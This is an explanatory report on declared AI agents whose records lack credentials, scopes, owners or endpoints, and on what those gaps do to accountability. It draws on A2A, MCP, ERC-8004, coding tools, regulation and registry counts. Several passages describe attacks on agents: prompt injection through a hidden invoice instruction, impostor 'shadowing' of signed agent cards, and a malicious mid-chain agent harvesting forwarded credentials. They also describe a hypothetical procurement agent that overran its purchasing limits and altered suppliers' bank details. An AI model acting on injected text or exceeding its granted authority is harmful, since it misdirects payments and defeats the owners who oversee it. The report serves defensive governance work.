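# Incomplete bindings on declared AI agents: missing credentials, scopes and owners, and what they do to accountability

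## What a declared agent is and what its binding contains

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person or organisation and works towards it with little supervision. It reads files, sends messages, buys things and changes records in other systems. Ordinary software also runs unattended, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an agent can adapt to an under-specified request, which makes its exact actions hard to list in advance.

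A declared agent is an AI agent that appears in some record, such as a registry entry, a description that its operator publishes on the web, a configuration file, or a line in a company's inventory. The record may outlast the agent or come before it, so a declared agent need not be running. An undeclared agent is one that runs without appearing in any record, such as an assistant that an employee connects to the company mailbox without telling anyone. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) uses "declared" in another sense, in which software declares itself by telling the service it visits that it is an agent. An agent can be declared in the first sense but not the second. For example, an agent on its company's inventory may log in to a supplier's website through an ordinary browser session, and the supplier will take it for a human customer.

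A binding is the checkable link from a declared agent to four things: an identity with a credential to prove it, a set of permissions, an owner and an endpoint (the network address where others can reach the agent). An incomplete binding lacks at least one of the four. These gaps matter most when something has gone wrong and an investigator must trace an action to an agent and the agent to a person.

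Two papers from January 2025 developed the idea of tying agents to identities. Chan and colleagues defined "identity binding" as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, to one running copy of the agent, or to its actions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues argued that anyone who deals with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for what it is doing.

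### An invoice agent with a complete record

In this invented example, the accounts department of a company called Harrow Tiles runs an agent called pay-01. The agent reads e-mailed invoices, matches each one to an order and pays the supplier. The company's inventory holds the following record.

| Part of the binding | Entry for pay-01 | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The name pay-01, with a digital certificate that no other program holds | Who acted? |
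| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox; pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 per invoice; expires 31 December | By what right? |
| Owner | Dana Okafor, head of accounts payable | Who answers? |
| Endpoint | An address on the finance network where the agent accepts tasks and a command to stop | Where can someone reach it or stop it? |

The identity entry can be ambiguous, because a name can stand for a piece of software or for one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force that people who write Internet standards have not always kept the two apart. Chan and colleagues call the running copy an instance and compare it to a computer process, which gets its own number from the operating system. Harrow Tiles runs only one copy of pay-01 in the example, but if it ran three with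 the same certificate, the certificate would identify the software without showing which copy had made a mistake.

Permissions are separate from identity, and neither can replace the other. Knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little", in Flanagan's words, about whether the request should be allowed. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning the name of the person who granted it.

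The owner is the person or organisation that must answer for the agent and can order it stopped. The operator is whoever runs it. At Harrow Tiles, Okafor is the owner and the outside contractor who runs the server is the operator; in a small firm one person might be both. An owner entry need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs redress, much as an Internet provider can share a subscriber's details in a criminal investigation. They are cautious because less anonymity can expose people to harassment and make whistleblowing harder. Flanagan also worries that agent identifiers could let different services piece together a person's activities from what that person's agents do. A binding can therefore be complete and still confidential, provided that someone with a legitimate need can check it.

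### Keys, tokens, accounts and logs

Most of the mechanisms behind these entries are older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says many of agents' identity problems have "plagued identity management systems for decades".

A credential is whatever an agent presents to prove an identity. The most common simple credential is the API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and the key is a long string of characters that the calling program sends with each request. The service looks up the string and allows the request if it finds a match. A key that stays valid for months or years is a static credential, and it works for whoever holds it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that anyone can copy such a key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies.

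OAuth is a standard for giving a service narrower access than a password would. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she shares her password, the printing service gets full access to her account, and she cannot revoke that access without also cutting off every other service that has the password. Under OAuth, she logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. That server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific scope and lifetime. The scope is the stated limits on what the holder may do. For example, it may let the holder view the photos but not delete them. The photo site checks the token whenever the printing service presents it.

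One variant of OAuth matters for agents in particular. A program can obtain a token on its own behalf, or under an earlier arrangement with the server, while no person approves anything at the time. Such a token has a scope, but nothing in that procedure requires it to lead back to a human being. (OAuth's own term "resource owner" is also a trap here. It means the party who can grant access to the photos, and that party may have no control over the printing service at all.)

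A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies used them for backups and nightly reports long before they had agents, and a team with a deadline may well give a new agent an existing account. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical procurement assistant that runs on an old account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that breach the company's limits. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details. No named person sponsors it, its credentials are long-lived, and the evidence is a mixture of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

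An audit log records the time, the account or credential, the action and usually the result of each event in a system. It can identify the actor only as specifically as the credential does. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), separates the task of linking each action to the software identity that took it from the task of linking the agent to the user behind it. The second task depends on a record of delegation, the grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. Agents can pass that authority on to further agents, but Chan and colleagues observe that an OAuth token cannot connect a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it, or track an agent from one service to the next.

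### Agent cards and the two protocols

An agent card is a machine-readable declaration used in Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents from different makers interact. The A2A specification defines the card as a document in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, that describes an agent's identity, capabilities, skills, endpoint and authentication requirements. One agent reads another's card to find out what it offers, then hands it a task without a human brokering the exchange. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation; the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). That version added signed cards, which let a reader check which key signed the card and whether anyone has altered it since.

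The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as "look up order" or "make payment". An MCP server offers the tools, and the application that contains the model connects to that server through a component called a client. At Harrow Tiles, the link to the bank might go through an MCP server, while a supplier's agent could use A2A to ask pay-01 about a late payment. MCP cannot by itself enforce the user consent and access controls that its specification calls for. The people who build on it have to do that, so an agent can follow the protocol correctly and still have a poor binding.

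### Taking the parts away one at a time

Suppose pay-01 misreads an invoice and sends Norden Clay £4,200 that the company owed to Norden Glaze. Both are approved suppliers. With the full record, the finance team can sort this out quickly. The payment log shows pay-01's certificate. The amount and the payee fall within the agent's permissions, so it made an error but did not exceed its authority. Okafor decides to halt the agent, and the contractor sends the command to the address on file.

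Now suppose the identity is missing. The agent has no certificate and pays through an API key that a second agent and a nightly script also use. The log shows only the key, so the team cannot tell which of the three programs made the payment. The other entries in the record are still correct, but nobody can connect the agent they describe with the missing money.

If the binding records the agent's identity but not its permissions, the team knows that pay-01 made the payment and that the bank accepted it. This shows what the credential could do, but not whether the agent was authorized to make the payment. Without a record of how much the agent might pay, and to whom, the team can't tell whether the agent overstepped its limits or its owner set them too wide, and those two faults need different repairs.

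If the binding names no owner, the log and the limits still give a clear account of the payment but don't show who is answerable for it, so the matter stalls. The contractor can switch the server off but does not know how many other suppliers are waiting for money that day, and has no authority to take that risk. Nobody has the job of ringing Norden Glaze to apologise.

The loss of the endpoint shows up last, when everyone agrees that pay-01 must stop and Okafor gives the order, but no one knows where to send it. The bank can partly work around this by refusing the certificate from now on. That ends the payments, but the agent goes on reading the mailbox and using whatever other access it has. The workaround also depends on the identity entry, because if three programs share a key, cancelling it stops all three, as in the printing-service problem.

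### Absent, stale, false and shared bindings

An absent part is the easiest defect to find, since a program can count empty fields. Three other defects leave every field full.

A stale binding was once accurate but no longer is. For example, Okafor leaves the company in June, and the record still names her in September. Permissions also go stale when a temporary grant for the year-end rush stays on file after the bank has withdrawn it. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem for certificates of an agent's properties, because claims about its future behaviour could become outdated the longer it operates.

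A false binding is one that was untrue from the start. Agent cards can contain false bindings because their publishers write them. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, describes the card as a "self-describing manifest", and Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for where the agent's model came from or how it behaves. A malicious or careless operator can publish any card it likes. A signature does little to prevent this, because it ties the claim to a key but does not verify the claim. Outside certification can also fail. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and they cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

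In a shared binding, the entry is accurate but applies to several agents at once. The standard example is an API key that several agents use. An owner field that reads "Finance team" creates a similar problem, because it covers a dozen people without making any one of them responsible. An inventory would show such records as complete, but a shared key can make it as hard for an investigator to tell who acted as an empty field would. The number of empty fields is therefore at best a lower bound on the number of records that would fail in use.

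Even a binding with none of these defects cannot guarantee that an agent behaves as declared. Otsuka and colleagues define an AI agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what the agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do, and a credential covers only the declaration. Hidden text in an invoice (a prompt injection) could make pay-01 pay the wrong party under a valid certificate. The binding would not prevent that payment, but it would help people trace it and stop the next one.

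### Attribution, accountability and liability

Attribution means establishing as fact which agent took an action and under whose authority. Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which somebody has to explain the action, put it right, and change or stop the agent. Legal liability concerns who must bear the loss, which the law settles, in court if necessary.

The three are easy to separate at Harrow Tiles. Without a recorded owner, the team can still attribute the payment to pay-01, but no one is accountable for it. If the identity is missing instead, Okafor may accept responsibility for every payment program in her department without knowing which one went wrong. The company still owes Norden Glaze £4,200, regardless of what is in the log.

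Chan and colleagues distinguish attribution from responsibility in their account of identity binding. They compare a binding to the number plate that associates a car with a driver, and argue that it can be useful even when the person or company it leads to is not fully responsible. For example, responsibility might be shared among an employee who used the agent, a manager who reviewed its actions and the corporation that employs them both. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Her example is a software travel agent that overspends its user's budget. Knowing which parties took part, what authority they had and what they did would "presumably help" in deciding who should bear the cost. The hedge seems right, because those facts do not decide the question.

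Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk without assigning responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. This finding concerns dedicated rules, and contract law and other general law remain in place. Chan and colleagues expect bindings to help existing law reach agents, for instance by providing evidence that an agent entered into a contract for a particular principal. An AI agent is not a legal entity, so any claim has to be made against a person or an organisation, and someone has to be able to show which one.

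## What protocols, products and rules require

An agent's record can satisfy every rule of its protocol and still leave the binding incomplete, because the protocols were designed to solve other problems. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reduces each design to one question: what an agent can do (MCP), which agent handles a given task (A2A), and which agents others can trust (ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain). None of these questions covers who answers for an agent, and the protocols' required fields reflect that omission.

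### The fourteen fields of an A2A card

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts fourteen fields in the version 1.0 agent card, eight of them required. Google Cloud's reference marks the same eight as required.

| Field | Required? | Content | Bearing on the binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| name | Yes | A human-readable name | Identity, as a label only |
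| description | Yes | The agent's purpose, in plain language | None |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | One or more URLs, with the protocol used at each | Endpoint |
| version | Yes | The agent's version number | Identity, as a label only |
| capabilities | Yes | Features such as streaming | None |
| defaultInputModes | Yes | Types of media the agent accepts | None |
| defaultOutputModes | Yes | Types of media the agent returns | None |
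| skills | Yes | Tasks the agent offers, with keywords | None |
| provider | No | An organisation's name and website | Owner, in part |
| securitySchemes | No | Ways in which a caller can authenticate | Callers' credentials |
| securityRequirements | No | Schemes and scopes that a caller needs | Callers' permissions |
| signatures | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card | Identity |
| documentationUrl | No | A link to documentation | None |
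| iconUrl | No | A link to a picture | None |

The endpoint is the only part of the binding that every card must contain. Each interface needs a URL, which must be a full HTTPS address in production. But several agents may share one URL, and the protocol lets the server's operator choose the format of the string that distinguishes them.

The provider field is the closest thing on the card to a record of the agent's owner. A publisher who fills it in must give an organisation's name and web address, but the field has no place for a person, a department or a phone number to call when something goes wrong. The organisation named may also be the agent's operator rather than its owner.

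The two security fields set out what a caller must present to the agent, not what the agent itself may do elsewhere. Harrow Tiles could use them to require that suppliers' agents log in through OAuth before they ask pay-01 about a late payment. The card has no field for the £5,000 limit on pay-01's own payments, so even a card with all fourteen fields filled in would lack the agent's permissions.

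Suppose Harrow Tiles publishes a valid card with only the required fields: the name "Invoice agent", a sentence about its purpose, a URL, a version number, no special capabilities, text as input and output, and one skill called "answer payment queries". A supplier's agent that fetches the card learns where to send a question, but not whose agent will receive it or how to log in. The web address helps a little, since a card on Harrow Tiles' own domain presumably comes from someone who controls that domain. A copy in someone else's catalogue is weaker evidence, because whoever supplied it could have changed the address.

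Signing is meant to catch that kind of change. The publisher first puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same string. The publisher then signs the string with a private key and attaches the signature, the key's identifier and the address of the matching public key. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which an impostor copies a trusted card and alters only the endpoint. The altered copy fails a check against the original publisher's key. But the impostor can sign it again with another key and point to the matching public key, so the reader still has to know which key to expect. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work.

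Filling in every optional field would still leave gaps. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned the text of the specification into a model of 37 states and 76 transitions, and searched it for attacks that a party could carry out without breaking any rule. They found eleven vulnerabilities, even though they assumed that everyone follows all the requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, including signing.

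One of the eleven directly affects attribution. A2A establishes identity separately on each connection and does not carry it to the next. If pay-01 asks a currency agent for help, and the currency agent asks a bank's agent, the bank's agent can authenticate the currency agent but cannot verify that the request began with pay-01. This is by design. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* specifies that the underlying connection handles user and client identity and that messages carry none. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a malicious agent in the middle of such a chain could collect the credentials that others forward through it. They reported the problem to the protocol's maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

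### ERC-8004: an owner without an endpoint

ERC-8004, which dates from August 2025, specifies how to register agents on Ethereum. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single party can rewrite. Registering an agent creates a token, a ledger entry that its holder can transfer to someone else. The registry numbers these tokens in sequence. A token can point to a registration file, a JSON document stored elsewhere with the agent's name, description, image and endpoints.

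Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three versions of the registration function. One takes a pointer to the registration file and extra data, one takes only the pointer, and one takes nothing, with a comment that the pointer comes later. The shortest valid registration is therefore a number and the address of the wallet that holds the token. The standard also requires the pointer to lead to the registration file. These two rules are consistent only if the requirement applies once somebody sets the pointer, and the standard gives no deadline for doing so. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) accordingly separates "minting", the creation of the token, from "activation", the first time the pointer is not empty.

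Activation does not guarantee an endpoint either. The file has a prescribed structure, but listing endpoints is optional (agents "may" advertise them), and a listed endpoint can be a wallet address, which cannot receive a command to stop. Quicknode (2026), which documents the standard for developers, describes the file as "only as durable as the host that serves it". If the host shuts down, the ledger still shows a pointer to the file, but a binding that was complete is now stale. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) notes that optional and externally hosted metadata cannot be relied on to be available or machine-readable. The next section reports how often the files are missing.

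The owner entry, by contrast, is never empty. Whoever holds the token owns the agent, and if the holder sells it, the ledger shows the new owner at once, so the entry does not go stale as Okafor's name did after she left Harrow Tiles. But the entry is a poor guide to accountability, because a wallet address derives from a cryptographic key and the standard does not require anyone to connect it to a name. An investigator can establish that one wallet controlled both an agent and its payments and still not know whom to question.

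A2A requires an endpoint and ERC-8004 requires an owner, but neither requires both. An ERC-8004 registration file can link to an A2A card, so a careful publisher can provide both. The combined record still contains no named person and no statement of what the agent may do on its owner's behalf.

### Authorization in MCP

An MCP server can conform to the protocol with no access control whatever. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the release of 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. Servers that offer it over the web should follow a version of the OAuth procedure:

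1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, points to a document that identifies the authorization server, and should indicate the scope that the request needs.
2. The client obtains an identifier. This can be a web address that describes the client, an earlier registration or, as a fallback for older systems, registration on the spot.
3. The client opens a browser, where the user approves the access.
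4. The authorization server issues a token for use at that one MCP server.
5. The client repeats the request with the token, and the MCP server must check that the token was meant for it.

The client determines which scopes to request during this exchange. If the server's refusal includes a scope, the client uses it. Otherwise, the client requests every scope the server has listed. If the server has listed none, the client leaves the scope out of its request, and the authorization server must either apply a default or reject the request. The specification does not require a server to list every scope it may demand, because the scope can depend on the details of the request.

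An agent's permissions can also grow during a task. Suppose pay-01 has a token that lets it read files on the accounting server, and halfway through a reconciliation it needs to correct one. The server refuses and specifies the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers the missing scope and all those it requested before. This "step-up" preserves the agent's earlier access, but the set of scopes only gets larger. An investigator would need to know which scopes the token carried at the time of the disputed action, and couldn't establish that from the first or latest grant alone.

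The identifier in step 2 belongs to the client application, not to a person or to one running copy of an agent. A user approves the access in step 3, but someone who clicked "allow" in March may have no authority over the agent in September. MCP also permits the OAuth variant in which no person approves anything.

The rules are looser still for STDIO servers, which run as programs on the same machine as the client and exchange text with it directly. These servers should take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings of the machine or process they run in, instead of using the OAuth procedure. The protocol treats a short-lived token with a narrow scope the same as a static API key shared with several other programs.

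### Why designers leave fields empty

An A2A card describes how clients must authenticate but does not supply the credentials. The plainest reason is that the card usually sits at a standard web path where any program can fetch it, so including a working key would give it to everybody. Red Hat (2025) says that credentials for connecting to an agent must not appear in its card. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, written before version 1.0, "strongly discouraged" putting plaintext secrets there and expected clients to obtain credentials through another channel.

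Some other details, such as an internal agent's address or the description of a confidential skill, are sensitive but not secret. A2A therefore lets an agent offer an extended card to authenticated callers, and a registry can show a partner more than it shows the public. Someone who checks only the public card may conclude that a binding lacks details that a business partner can read in full.

The permissions an agent needs are often unsettled when someone writes its declaration, because its task is still unsettled. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that agents work for long periods across several systems and may need additional privileges as new information turns up. Granting every conceivable permission on the first day would make the record tidier but the agent more dangerous. Ghumare explains that A2A lets an agent that lacks a credential or a human approval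 put its task into a waiting state and explain what it needs. The client can supply it, refuse, or pass the request up to its own client. The waiting state grants nothing by itself, and the agent must not assume that a credential obtained for one interruption covers later messages.

Designers also want people to adopt their protocols. According to Red Hat, A2A treats agents as standard enterprise applications, so a company can keep its existing login system. MCP uses only a subset of the OAuth standards, for simplicity. A hobbyist can publish a weather agent in an afternoon without setting up an authorization server, which seems to harm no one. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, and nobody has shown how much the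 optional rules contributed to them. The drawback for security is clearer. Lotfi and colleagues object that A2A recommends important security controls or makes them optional, including the only means of verifying an agent's identity when a client first discovers it.

### Late binding and real defects

In programming, late binding means connecting a name to the thing it stands for only when the program needs that thing. Much of what looks absent from an agent's declaration is late binding in this sense. But people could excuse any empty field as late binding, because someone might fill it later. An absence is reasonable late binding if a later step supplies the missing part before the agent relies on it and leaves a record that an investigator can find. Otherwise, it is a defect.

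An agent card can omit a credential without weakening accountability, provided that the client obtains one and the service logs which one. Scopes can likewise be missing from a web-based MCP connection if the authorization server keeps a history of the tokens it issued. Without that history, late binding still gives the agent valid permissions, but nobody can reconstruct them afterwards, which is a defect in accountability.

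An empty ERC-8004 pointer is normal in the minutes or days after registration, while the developer prepares the file. It becomes a defect once the agent takes work from others or the developer abandons the agent. The standard does not distinguish these cases, so an observer has to judge from the agent's age and activity.

How much a missing securitySchemes field matters depends on what the agent does. The weather agent needs no login because it gives everyone the same answer. If pay-01's card lists no scheme, either the endpoint accepts payment queries from anybody, which is dangerous, or it requires a login that the card omits, which is merely inconvenient. A client cannot tell from the card alone which is true. Similarly, an unsigned card is less worrying when a client fetches it directly from the company's own domain than when it has passed through a catalogue.

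In A2A and MCP, no later step supplies a missing owner. The procedures fetch credentials, negotiate scopes and resolve addresses while the agent runs, because it would stop working without them. But the agent works equally well without an owner, so nothing prompts anyone to add one. ERC-8004 assigns an owner immediately, but that owner is a wallet.

When the parties have a contract, the protocols can reasonably leave ownership to contracts and company inventories, which is where Harrow Tiles and its bank have already settled it. That does not help two strangers whose agents connected through a card, and Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry where they might look each other up.

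### Whose name coding tools record

Products make choices that protocols leave open. Tools that write software show these choices clearly because every change leaves a record. A commit is a saved change to the code. A pull request proposes a set of commits for others to review, and merging adds them to the shared code. For *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the documentation of four coding agents, the controls of the platforms those agents work on, and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. They then mapped nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result, and noted whose identity each tool records.

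| Tool | Under the agent's or product's name | Under the user's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Commits, with the user as co-author; the pull requests it opens | Task assignment; pull requests from an automation, which carry its creator's name |
| Devin | Commits, under the Devin bot | Comments that the user writes in Devin's review interface |
| Cursor | Commits with a badge showing that they came from Cursor | Automations, until a team takes them over and they run on a shared service account |
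| Claude Code | A co-author line on commits, which the user can turn off | Replies to reviewers, with a label in the text |

Copilot lists the agent as the author and the person as the co-author. When Claude Code answers a reviewer, it posts from the person's own account. An investigator who searched the platform for everything Okafor's colleague had written would also find replies written by a model, identifiable only by a label in the body of each. Cursor's documentation does not make clear whether the agent or the user counts as the author of a commit, though Cursor's badge proves which product the commit came from.

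Cursor also has the strongest proof of identity that Farrag and Saber found, a token that any service can check against published keys. The token identifies a run of the agent and expires after five minutes. It is sent with the agent's requests to other services but is not attached to the commit, so it helps an investigation only if the receiving service recorded it.

GitHub's audit log has a marker for events whose actor is an AI agent, but its record of approvals is weaker. Cursor sells a feature that assesses the risk of a pull request and can approve the request if the risk is below a threshold set by the customer. When a team has taken over the automation, the automation acts through the shared service account, and Farrag and Saber found no page stating that GitHub would mark that account as an agent. The log entry for a submitted review has no field for whether the reviewer approved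 the change or only commented on it, and the log keeps such entries for 180 days.

Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, even where Cursor's own product does the evaluating. None of the eighteen policy documents refers to any of the nine events in the sense that programmers use, and no tool's documentation describes a log record showing that a person did the checking that the terms require.

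The mapping covers what vendors wrote, which may differ from what their tools do. Its claims that something is missing from the vendors' documentation are fragile, and later readers of the same pages refuted five of the study's first eight such claims. The statements about whose name appears on a commit are more reliable because they are based on passages that Farrag and Saber archived.

### EU and US rules

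The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14, in Farrag and Saber's summary, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

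The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying invoices, and Farrag and Saber find nothing in the classification that makes coding agents high-risk. Many business agents therefore fall outside these duties.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The date for a particular system is in the current consolidated text.

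Article 26(2) requires people to be assigned to oversee a system. This resembles an owner rule, but one person could oversee forty agents built on the same system, and the article does not require any of their records to name that person. The Act's register of high-risk systems includes names and contact details, chiefly those of the supplier. These would lead an investigator to the company that built the software, which may know nothing about an agent that a customer deployed.

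In the United States, NIST's concept paper on agent identity proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could use existing standards to identify and authorize agents. It invites comments but imposes no requirements. An older NIST catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls for organisations to assign managers to the accounts on their systems, including service accounts. That helps when an agent has its own account, but when several agents share one, the individual agents may have no manager even though the account does.

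Singapore's framework for agentic AI makes human accountability one of its four pillars and, according to Farrag and Saber, divides it among roles in an organisation. None of the EU, US or Singaporean texts discussed here requires a named owner for each agent. GitHub's terms of service come closer. They allow a machine account only if an individual human sets it up and accepts the terms on the machine's behalf, and they hold the account's owner ultimately responsible for what the machine does.

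## Counts of public registries and agent cards

Anyone can read the ERC-8004 registries and most agent cards, so researchers have counted how often publishers leave out the parts that the protocols make optional. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* gives the most detailed count. It covers all 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains from the standard's launch on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 until 13 May 2026. Ethereum had 32,343 registrations, while Base and BNB Smart Chain, which charge lower fees, had 50,985 and 90,145.

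### Missing pointers, files and services

The researchers read every registration and every later pointer change from the ledger. They replayed the changes in sequence to find where each agent's pointer led on 13 May, then fetched the file at that address. They have the full history of each pointer but only one snapshot of the files. A file may have been available in March and gone by May, or the reverse.

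They sorted the registrations into five classes: no pointer, a pointer that led to no file, a file that did not comply with the standard, a valid file that declares no service, and a valid file that declares at least one. A service here is an entry in the file's list of endpoints, such as a web address, an A2A card or an MCP server. The table merges the second and third classes. Some of its figures come from subtraction and may be off by a point.

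| State of the registration | Ethereum | Base | BNB Smart Chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pointer | 53% | 37% | 9% |
| Pointer, but no file or a non-compliant one | 18% | 36% | 8% |
| Valid file, no declared service | 26% | 12% | 79% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 15% | 4% |

On Ethereum, more than half of the registrations have no pointer. On Base, over a third have no pointer, and about as many again have a pointer but no valid file, mainly because a quarter of all Base registrations have a file that does not comply with the standard. Most registrations on BNB Smart Chain have a valid file, but few of those files list a service. Across the three blockchains, roughly 12,000 registrations, or 7%, have both a valid file and a declared service.

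A file counted as compliant only if its "type" field exactly matched the standard's prescribed identifier, so a useful file with an old or misspelt identifier would fail. But this strictness explains little of the shortfall. When the researchers also counted services in non-compliant files, the shares rose only to 3.5% on Ethereum, 15.9% on Base and 5.2% on BNB Smart Chain.

BNB Smart Chain has so many valid files partly because 81% of its agents store the file inside the pointer, as encoded text on the ledger. Such a file can't disappear when a web host shuts down, but it may still contain very little. Two templates account for 85% of the agents there that have a usable description, and most of those agents advertise trading. A few registration tools probably produced most of these files, so the high compliance rate may be due more to good templates than to careful owners.

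Few of the empty pointers look like reasonable late binding. Among agents that got their pointer after registration, 92% on Ethereum, 93% on BNB Smart Chain and 84% on Base got it within a day. An agent that has gone a week without a pointer will probably never get one. Ethereum's registry received more than 13,000 registrations on its first day, over three months before the count ended, so many of its empty pointers were already old.

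### Declared endpoints and working ones

The study's abstract describes the registrations in the table's last row as having a "live" service endpoint, but its main text calls the services "declared". An appendix on agent quality shows that "declared" is accurate. The researchers recorded whether the file listed any services, and they describe no attempt to contact them.

The closest thing in the appendix to a test of whether agents work is a check of whether an agent's ".well-known" address, the standard web path for machine-readable files, resolved. It did for 1.9% of agents on Base, 1.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain. This is not a good measure of working agents either, because an agent can accept tasks without such a file, and a server can keep serving the file after the agent has stopped. The 3%, 15% and 4% are therefore upper limits on the share of registrations with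 a valid file and a working endpoint. Nobody has measured how much lower the true figures are.

Some declared services would not let anyone send an agent a task or a command to stop. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, analysed the services that Ethereum's first 10,000 agents declared. Ordinary web addresses made up 56%, A2A endpoints 8%, e-mail addresses 7% and MCP endpoints 3%. The more common domains included GitHub, where programmers publish code, and the social network X. A link to a repository or a profile might help an investigator find the people behind an agent, but it's a poor substitute for an address where the agent itself can be reached. An e-mail address at least gives the investigator someone to write to.

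*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that ERC-8004 define a single test of whether an agent is live, so that every directory hides the same empty entries. It suggests checking whether the pointer resolves and whether the file complies. These checks would remove the placeholders, but they would also pass an agent whose file is intact on the ledger but whose server closed months ago.

### The first 10,000 agents on Ethereum

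The figures for a registry depend heavily on which registrations a researcher examines. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* covers agents 0 to 9,999, all registered within 7.7 hours on 29 January. By 9 April, 7,856 still had no pointer. Of the 2,144 that had one, only 72 led to a file that a program could parse. Most of the other addresses returned an ordinary web page or an error page, and the rest returned nothing, timed out or were unreachable. Two of the 72 files had disappeared by the time the dataset's author went back to archive them, so the ledger still held two pointers that no longer worked.

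Fewer than 1% of these early agents had a valid file, compared with 29% of all Ethereum registrations in the larger study. Both results can be right if later registrations were much better. If few of the early agents changed after April, which fits the finding that late updates are rare, then about two in five of the later Ethereum registrations had a valid file and about two in five had no pointer. Registrations from the launch-day rush were unusually bad, so they are not representative of the standard as a whole.

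The 72 agents with files also don't represent the other 9,928 well. Their operators chose to publish machine-readable descriptions, so they probably run more active and finished products than most. Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that 67 of the 10,000 agents declared a service and only 19 combined a file, a service, feedback from someone else and a registration on another blockchain.

### What a wallet can and cannot establish

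Every ERC-8004 entry has a wallet as its owner, so the studies can report how many agents each wallet holds but not what share of agents have no owner.

On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents, and on Base they hold 54.9%. Much of Ethereum's concentration comes from batch registration, in which one transaction creates many agents. On that chain, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, with up to 182 in a single transaction. Ownership of the first 10,000 agents is similarly concentrated, with 394 wallets holding all of them. The ten largest hold 51.4%, one wallet has 779 agents, and the median wallet has three. Mafrur and Khusumanegara caution that the large holders may be developers, testers or infrastructure providers, which is common when a system is new.

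Ownership looks far more evenly spread on BNB Smart Chain, where the top 1% of wallets hold 12.1% of agents. This does not establish that more people own agents there, because one person can open any number of wallets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found signs of this among the wallets that leave reviews of agents. The researchers traced who had first put money into each reviewer's wallet and grouped wallets that led back to the same source. These groups included 59.2% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 73.5% on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base. This is a good reason not to treat a count of wallets as a count of people, although a common source of funds is not conclusive, since unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange might share it, and the analysis covers reviewers rather than owners.

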